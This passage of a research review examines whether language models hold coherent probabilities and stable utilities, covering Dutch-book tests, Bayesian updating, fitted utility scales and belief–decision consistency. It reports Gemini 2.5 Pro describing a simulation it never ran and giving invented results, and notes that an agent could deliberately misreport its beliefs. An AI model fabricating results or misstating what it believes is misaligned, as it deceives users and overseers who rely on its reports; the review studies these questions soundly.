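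That is plausible for a network trained only to predict text, but developers train models further. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked one such model each question five times. For 95% of the questions, it gave the same number every time. Goldstein's construction works only if the model puts less than half its probability on the forecast it is most likely to state. Models don't have to meet that condition, so "never" is too strong. The answers in this experiment were still incoherent, so the conflicts between them must have had some other source.

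### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence using a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Under this theorem, the probabilities stated for a finite list of events all agree with a single probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because of the "if and only if", no other check of the same answers could show that they are incoherent if they pass this test. Unlike Savage's theorem, the test needs only the answers the model actually gave. It also doesn't require knowing which events happen.

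The test starts by listing the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. For rain today and rain tomorrow, there are four. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy a ticket at the model's price and negative to sell one. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

Σ bᵢ · (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), summed over all events i.

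The bettor chooses stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1 to maximise the profit in the worst outcome. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The maximum is zero if the answers are coherent and positive if they aren't.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next-day return would be between −1 and 0, in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

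This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would work. In general, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest ε such that changing each answer by at most ε can make them all coherent. The guaranteed profit can't be higher because, if the adjusted probabilities were the true ones, each ticket would be mispriced by at most ε. The bettor's average profit would then be at most ε per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the bettor can always guarantee the full ε.

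Forecasts with a low score can still be bad. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. For each pair, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about each of the 14 events these ranges can form, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked every question in a new session, as if the questions came from different users.

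For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding can't explain profits of this size, because the model gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.00005.

That was the best result among 15 models. The worst was 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2, which means that any coherent forecast would differ from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points on average. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so strong general abilities didn't guarantee the most coherent answers. But the ranking could change with different prompts, because Andrews and Sarkar used only one format to compare the models.

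The Brier score measured accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied by a factor of about 100. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More capable models may do better on both, so this correlation doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate. Some models may also have seen the period's returns during training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

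Questions about combinations of events made the answers less coherent. In one experiment the prompt showed the returns of two stocks, and the model forecast each stock separately as well as all 16 combinations of their ranges. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Questions linking several days had a similar effect.

Part of this is automatic, because adding events can never lower the largest guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions each. In some sets, the combined events added up exactly to one of the single events, which gave the model an extra equation to satisfy. Incoherence was higher in these sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. The model's answers were thus least coherent for combined events, whose probabilities determined which plan was best in the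 umbrella example.

Irrelevant details had an even larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The two with the largest effects were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic. A gut feeling about a stock could conceivably carry some information, but the model's probabilities should still be consistent with each other. One likely explanation is that mentioning 70% pulls the answers about an event and its opposite in the same direction, so they no longer add up to 1.

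Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but naming the company, adding a news headline or prescribing a forecasting procedure made them less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar tested all these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Separate chats and a single chat

When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and war. They tested three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when it answered each question in a separate chat.

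| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the US presidential election in 2028? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures before 2027? | 10% |

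Filbry and colleagues tried ten scenarios for each rule on three models. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half the scenarios. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, violations became much rarer for all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, in one.

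These rates count every violation equally, however small. Each answer was also sampled only once, at a setting that allows some randomness, so chance may have caused some of the conflicts. Some pairs of descriptions are also not quite equivalent. For example, one pair asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether they will "strike down" them, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Even so, the difference between separate chats and a single chat is too large for these problems to explain easily.

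Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next. The single-chat result shows less about what a model believed beforehand, because once it has answered 50% for a Democrat, it can find the answer for everyone else by subtraction. If the other question came first, the model might answer 55% and then give a Democrat 45%. Each chat would be coherent, but the answers would not come from a single probability. Repeating the same questions in different orders would show whether this happens.

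### Updating on evidence

An agent with one joint probability must also update its forecasts by Bayes' rule when it observes something. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models do this in a setting where the right update is simple. They gave models a list of results from a biased coin and had them continue it.

The order of the flips carries no information, so a Bayesian forecaster gives the next flip and any later flip the same chance of heads. This implies the *martingale property*: if the forecaster makes up some flips using its own predictions and adds them to the data, its forecast stays the same on average. Suppose it starts with every bias equally likely and sees 15 heads in 50 flips. Its probability of heads is 16/52, or about 0.308. If it imagines one more flip, the probability rises to 17/53 after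 heads and falls to 16/53 after tails. The average is

16/52 · 17/53 + 36/52 · 16/53 = 16/52,

which is what it was before. A forecaster whose average drifts has learned something from data it made up.

Falck and colleagues tested models from that time, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When given 50 real coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models passed, but GPT-4 often failed. Failures became frequent when the models generated 100 more flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases.

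This test used the models' distribution over strings, which is coherent whether or not a model passes. A model that fails predicts as if the coin's bias changed over time, although it was fixed. The failures on long lists are also weaker evidence, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, because even a small chance of error at each step makes an error likely over many steps. Later researchers found the problem in newer models too. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) documented violations of a martingale property and reduced them through additional training. According to work cited by Filbry and colleagues, language models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of the evidence.

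Their own experiments on updating used two games. In one, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and rates how well each candidate fits the answers so far. The researchers also asked the model how likely a "yes" was for each animal and question, and combined these numbers using Bayes' rule. If the model rates a "yes" to some question as 90% likely for an otter and 30% likely for a dog, a "yes" should triple the otter's probability relative to the dog's. This compares the model's ratings with what its own likelihood judgements imply. The list of animals is never complete, so the model adds candidates during the game. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because an animal missing from the list has probability zero and no evidence can raise it.

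In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model must classify a made-up protein from the results of experiments. The prompt contains the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of each measurement for each class, which is enough to calculate the correct probability of each class given the results.

In one small example, a protein belongs to one of four classes, all equally likely at first. The first measurement has a probability density of 0.354 if the protein belongs to the first class and 0.012 if it belongs to the third, and it practically excludes the other two. By Bayes' rule, the first class now has a probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer at once and 0.967 when it could write out its reasoning first.

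The full experiments showed the same pattern. Without written reasoning, all five models strayed far from Bayes' rule after only a few observations. By the end of both games, they gave the right answer a probability that was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player would. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it. They came close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B mostly stayed consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic slips and unfinished calculations. The models also kept rechecking correct results for thousands of tokens.

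In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, and the usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but could not run code. In one case it described a simulation it had not run and reported invented results, with a probability of 0.847 for a class whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation with a million samples per class and arrived at 0.266. With code, it did about as well as the ideal player over all the hard games, but the researchers tested no other model this way.

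Filbry and colleagues also compared reasoning models with BED-LLM, a system that keeps track of the animals and calculates the probabilities outside the model. The reasoning models did about as well on their own, although in an earlier study with older models, BED-LLM did clearly better.

These results show that current models can calculate correctly with a joint probability that someone gives them. ProteinWorld states the whole distribution in the prompt, so doing well on it doesn't show that a model's own forecasts, such as those about elections and wars, are coherent.

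### Does training help?

Training for accuracy should reduce incoherence, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. If a model gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 60%, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever occurs. With 50% for each, they would add up to 0.50. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) found this effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts. On a separate consistency test, the guaranteed profits from betting against the model's forecasts also fell, although the training didn't target consistency.

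Other researchers have targeted coherence more directly. Andrews reports that Betz and Richardson (2023) made models trained on artificial data more coherent by training them further on their own outputs. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian program, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Andrews takes such results as evidence that training can improve coherence, which is a weaker claim than saying that training can make all of a model's answers fit one distribution.

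He proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing what happened, so developers could apply it to forecasts of events far in the future. Andrews and Sarkar suggest the same but haven't tried it. The penalty couldn't replace a reward for accuracy, since the forecaster who expects every stock to rise by 150% would never incur it. It would also act only on the sets of questions used in training, so a model could remain incoherent on others.

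### Noisy reports or no single belief?

A model that gives incoherent answers might have coherent probabilities but output them with errors, or it might have no such probabilities and produce a separate estimate for each prompt.

Random error explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. If each answer were a coherent belief plus independent random noise, averaging five answers would typically cut the error by more than half. Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest improvement, as expected when nearly all the answers are the same each time.

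The errors could instead be systematic. For example, the note about the phone battery might pull every answer towards 70% without changing the underlying probabilities. But we can test this only if we specify how each kind of wording distorts the answers. If we can assume whatever errors we need, any set of answers is compatible with a coherent belief, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Researchers could estimate the distortions from some questions, correct for them in others, and check whether the corrected answers fit one distribution. Neither Andrews and Sarkar nor Filbry and colleagues did this. The network might also contain the probabilities in a form that no prompt brings out, in which case researchers would have to examine its internals to find them.

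Until someone finds such a correction or internal probability, the results from separate conversations fit better with the view that the models have no single belief to report. The answers are stable when the prompt is repeated, but change with details irrelevant to the event. How much this matters depends on the model and the questions. On the 14 simple events, GPT-OSS-120B's answers were on average within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, so one probability distribution describes them well, but a single distribution would describe Mistral Small 3.2's answers badly.

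Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their probabilities, so that the probabilities stay the same from one conversation to the next and people can inspect them. If such a system had one joint probability over its hypotheses, that probability would be in the record. The language model would read and update the record, and without it would have to start again with each new prompt.

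## Do learned agents act on stable utilities and their stated beliefs?

Forecasts concern only the belief half of the Savage decomposition. To fit the whole decomposition, an agent must also have stable utilities and make choices that follow from its beliefs and utilities. Researchers have mostly tested these requirements separately, by giving language models hypothetical choices.

### Fitting a utility scale to choices

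Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In one, the model receives a pet parrot, and in another, AI systems gain the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and told them to reply only with the letter of the one they preferred. They presented pairs in both orders and counted how often each model chose each description.

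To turn these counts into utilities, they used a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random number that varies from one answer to the next. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the utilities vary independently along bell curves, then

P(x is chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

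Suppose the variances of any two options' utilities add up to 1, and a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 84% of the time and a bicycle over an umbrella 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, each option's mean utility is one unit above the next. The parrot is then two units above the umbrella, and the model should pick it over the umbrella about 98% of the time, since Φ(2) is about 0.98. If the model does so only 60% of the time, no utilities with these variances fit all three results.

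The procedure yields a best-fitting set of utilities for any model, however inconsistent its answers, so the evidence for a stable utility function is how well those utilities predict choices that weren't used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became more accurate as models became larger and more capable. Preference cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed one.

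Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. But the prompt has no option to decline a comparison, so even someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would have to pick one. Combining the two orders also hides any bias towards the option listed first or second. A model that always replies "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks perfectly indifferent in the fit.

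Choices between certain outcomes can't test whether models maximise expected utility, so the researchers also offered lotteries. These can test it because the Thurstonian scale already measures how far apart the outcomes are in utility. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 2, an even chance of either should have utility 1. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable.

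It also shrank for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to work out itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each was. Jeffrey's formula for desirability requires this pattern.

Fitted utilities can also imply trade-offs that a model doesn't state in any single answer. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then used the curves to find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. This would be a serious problem if the model acted on such utilities.

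### Choices between close alternatives

A model can rank a varied list of outcomes well and still be inconsistent about small differences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same collection and made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They kept 100 ladders that passed their checks and compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, reversing the order in half the trials.

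If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. So as the outcome improves from one rung of a ladder to the next, the curve showing how often the model picks it over the alternative should never fall. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the curves met this condition. Yet when asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. So they generally identified the better outcome, but their choices in other comparisons didn't always reflect the improvement.

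This result is closer to Mazeika and colleagues' than it looks. A curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, so if each step had an independent 8% chance of going down, about 40% of the curves would fail. Random triples from a varied list also contain few close calls, where inconsistency is most likely. And a fall from 90% to 80% breaks the condition without creating a cycle, because the model still usually prefers the ladder's outcome.

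The condition is also lenient because a flat curve never falls, so a model whose choices were unaffected by the improvements would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Some flat curves are reasonable, since every version of a very good outcome may beat a poor alternative, but a high score alone doesn't show that a model responds consistently to improvements in an outcome.

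The same caution applies to the effect of reasoning. Allowing the three GPT-5.4 models to reason before answering raised their scores considerably.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
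| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Fewer curves showed a trend when the model used reasoning, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves. Reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The full GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning.

The results varied greatly by subject. With reasoning, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. If so, one utility function may describe a model well in some areas and badly in others.

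### Testing the axioms directly

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms separately. To test completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a changed answer or a refusal to compare as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options, including moral choices such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with a p% chance and $10 otherwise, and raised p from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.

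The independence test mixed each of two options with the same third one. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles pay $10 otherwise.

Models that reasoned before answering complied more with the axioms, across model families and sizes. But for continuity and independence, the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model can pass those two tests by doing the arithmetic correctly for that goal, even if it has no utility function of its own.

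These answers can be hard to interpret. In one transcript, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money. After going back and forth about what the question was testing, its reasoning settled on the reply "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30.

In further tests without an explicit goal, the same model chose between gambles almost exactly by expected money. But when prompted to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled. An agent with stable utilities could do this if it were playing a role, but then its choices would show the role's preferences rather than its own. The model also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. This resembles the behaviour in Ellsberg's problem, though one such choice might only mean that the model puts the unknown chance below 50%. If it also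 preferred the known chance when betting on the opposite event, no single probability could explain both choices.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied the choices models make without any reasoning. They described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and asked twelve models to pick one with a single token. For seven models with public weights, they could read the scores that the network gave the answers and then converted into probabilities. At the standard setting, the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. A common economic model of noisy choice has the same form, so they treated the scores as utilities.

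Within one prompt, this interpretation fits automatically because any two scores can be ordered. Testing the interpretation therefore requires checking whether the scores stay consistent across prompts.

| Property | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 | 0.836 |
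| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes lead through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

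The low reflexivity scores come from position bias. Most of the models with public weights preferred the first of two identical portfolios. That does no harm in itself, but if the portfolios differ slightly, a model may choose the worse one just because it is listed first. For the last four properties, Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by averaging over different orders, so a user who asks only once may see less consistent choices.

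In the last row, a score of 0.5 means that the odds between the first two portfolios changed by a factor of three. The ranking can stay the same despite such a change. For example, if a model chooses one portfolio 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and if they fall to 3 to 1, it still chooses that portfolio 75% of the time. An agent that always took its best option would show none of this instability in its choices.

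To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

V = μ − β · (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ the standard deviation, and β the aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 5% and 10%. At β = 0.003, their utilities are 7.0 and 4.6, so the model prefers the first. At β = 0.011, they are −1.0 and 3.6, so it prefers the second.

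These models avoided risk, while Qwen3-4B nearly ignored risk when it reasoned before choosing. The tasks and models also differ, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, anyone predicting an agent's choices from fitted utilities should fit them in the mode the agent will run in, with or without reasoning.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If the fitted numbers are utilities in the full sense, they should also predict what a model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they were still answering questions about their preferences.

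Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a stricter test. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in a particular group. The models' preferences were very coherent by the usual standard, since the fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs of outcomes with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no model scored below 0.889 in any domain.

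Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

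| Comparison | How often the first text won, excluding ties | Clear effects in the expected direction, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urgent request for effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first result comes from 8,400 pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is possible, but not one close to the effect of asking for more effort. The other two comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did.

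An expected utility maximiser might also write equally well in both cases. It might not believe in the sponsor, or it might think that better writing wouldn't improve its chances. Or both outcomes might be worth its full effort, since even a low-ranked outcome usually meant saving lives. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with how much the texts improved when the prompt asked for effort, unless the request changed how the model understood the task.

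A further experiment suggests that models do respond to what the sponsor will fund. When winning would support a harmful cause, the models' texts beat those written without a sponsor only 40.5% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A learned tendency to do less for harmful requests would explain the result even if the models don't weigh utilities.

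Fitted utilities may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone where to donate is much more like choosing between outcomes than a task such as translation is. So far, the as-if description holds best for behaviour similar to the choices used to fit it.

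The most direct evidence for the mechanistic claim comes from networks' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from this activity, to predict the utility of an outcome. In larger models, the probes explained choices almost as well as the Thurstonian fit. This shows that the network contains information related to its choices, but not that the choices depend on it. A network that only predicted how people write about famines would also contain information about how bad people consider them. A stronger test would change the internal value and check whether the model's choices and effort change accordingly.

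### When consistent choices don't reveal one belief

An agent can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences without combining them when it chooses. Andrews proposes testing whether an agent combines them, using theorems that, unlike Savage's, need only a finite number of choices.

The simpler theorem, by the economist Sydney Afriat, covers choices without uncertainty. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. Each day, it could have bought the other day's basket for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's choice implies that Monday's basket is better, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite.

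The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids such contradictions, including longer chains. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if a continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists that every purchase maximises. (For a concave function, each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before.)

A common measure of how badly an agent violates the axiom counts a basket as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of the money spent. The score is the largest e that leaves no contradiction, ignoring exact ties. The fruit buyer scores 0.8. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5. But they used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for contradictions.

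Echenique and Saito (2015) extended this approach to uncertainty. The agent now buys tickets that each pay $1 if a certain state occurs. For example:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 10 | 5 | $7.50 |
| Round 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 2 | 4 | $3.00 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test. In round 1 the agent could have afforded what it bought in round 2, but in round 2 it couldn't have afforded what it bought in round 1. So some utility function over pairs of ticket numbers fits both choices.

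Yet no single probability of rain fits both rounds if the agent maximises expected utility and never values an extra dollar more when it has more dollars. In round 1, it bought more rain tickets than dry tickets although they cost twice as much, so it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, which means a probability of at least 2/3. In round 2, it bought more dry tickets at equal prices, so the probability of rain can be at most 1/2.

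Echenique and Saito's axiom covers all contradictions of this kind. It applies to any list of pairs of payoffs from the data in which the first payoff in each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each round appears as often in first place as in second. Each pair's price ratio is the price of a ticket for the first payoff's state, in that payoff's round, divided by the price of a ticket for the second payoff's state, in its round. The axiom requires that the product of these ratios not exceed 1.

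Two pairs of payoffs show that the example violates the axiom. The payoff is larger in rain in round 1 ($10, against $5 in dry weather) and larger in dry weather in round 2 ($4, against $2 in rain). The product is (0.60/0.30) · (0.50/0.50) = 2.

The axiom follows from how a maximiser divides its budget. If it buys some tickets for every state and its utility function u is smooth, it buys until

P(s) · u′(x) = λ · p,

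where P(s) is the probability of state s, x the payoff there, u′(x) the utility of one more dollar, p the ticket price, and λ the value of one more dollar of budget in that round. When we multiply the price ratios, the probabilities cancel because the states are balanced, and the λs cancel because the rounds are. Only ratios of u′ remain. Each is at most 1, because an extra dollar is worth no more at the larger payoff.

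Conversely, by the theorem, if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, then some probability that gives every state a positive chance and some increasing, concave utility function together explain all the purchases.

Andrews also suggests a continuous score, under which one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. The score is again the largest e that leaves no violation. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1, while the ticket buyer scores 0.5 because each pair compares a payoff with one that is half as large.

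The choices in the example would make sense if the value of money depended on the weather. Allowing such dependence also made Savage's probability non-unique. Echenique and Saito have a separate test for state-dependent utility. An agent can therefore fail the first test because it has no stable belief, because its utility varies with the state, or because it sometimes likes risk.

According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this test on language models' choices. It would fill a gap, because many existing experiments state the probabilities in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster, for instance, give the model the portfolios' returns and risks, so it doesn't need any beliefs of its own.

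Mazeika and colleagues came closer in an experiment with 20 simple scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a better or a worse result. The models mostly valued the starting situations according to the results they were likely to lead to. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, this pattern disappeared. This suggests that the utilities reflect which results usually follow from which situations, but it doesn't show that a model would correctly combine its utilities with a new belief.

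### Do stated probabilities guide medical decisions?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares beliefs and decisions directly, with a weaker standard than expected utility. A *perturbed utility maximiser* chooses a probability λ(a) for each action a so as to maximise

Σ λ(a) · EU(a) − C(λ),

where C is a strictly convex penalty that usually makes it worthwhile to spread probability over several actions. With one common choice of C, an action whose expected utility is 1 higher than the only alternative's has a 73% chance of being chosen. The standard thus allows random choices, and it also covers some agents that guard against the worst case. But utility may depend only on the action and the true state, not on how the case is described. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit.

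If such an agent reports its beliefs truthfully, then once we know its stated probability, its action gives us no further information about the true state. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients. Of those 40, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its decisions then contain information that the stated 30% leaves out.

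Second, as the stated probability of disease rises, the agent must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. The researchers looked for any utilities that would produce this pattern, without assuming which actions were relatively better in that case.

They tested four model configurations on structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, a model gave a probability in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

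All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. For two of the last three models, the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement.

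Results were better on the second test. In nine combinations, decisions clearly moved in one direction as the stated probability rose. Six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

The models could have failed these tests without hiding what they believe. If a model rounds 27% and 33% to 30%, or its estimate varies between conversations, its decisions can contain information that its reports leave out, even though it reports as well as it can. An agent that passes both tests behaves, on those cases, as if it acts on its stated beliefs, but a capable agent could pass while deliberately misreporting what it believes. Showing that an agent's decisions actually come from the beliefs it states would require intervening on the beliefs themselves.

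The same experiment tested whether the probabilities were coherent with each other. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without another finding, weighted by how likely that finding is. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do better on the coherence tests. So stated probabilities can help predict decisions even if they don't come from one joint probability.

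### From single questions to long tasks

Most of these experiments involve one short answer with no real consequences. An agent that spends hours on a software project has to find its own options, estimate their effects and work with the results of its earlier steps. Small inconsistencies can matter more in such work. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from its own ranking at each choice, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of making 100 choices without a departure. How much harm a departure does depends on whether later steps can correct it.

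*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to describe such failures. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, which is all bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The paper uses *error-incoherence* for the share of error that comes from variance. A model with high bias looks like it is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas failures from high variance look more like industrial accidents.

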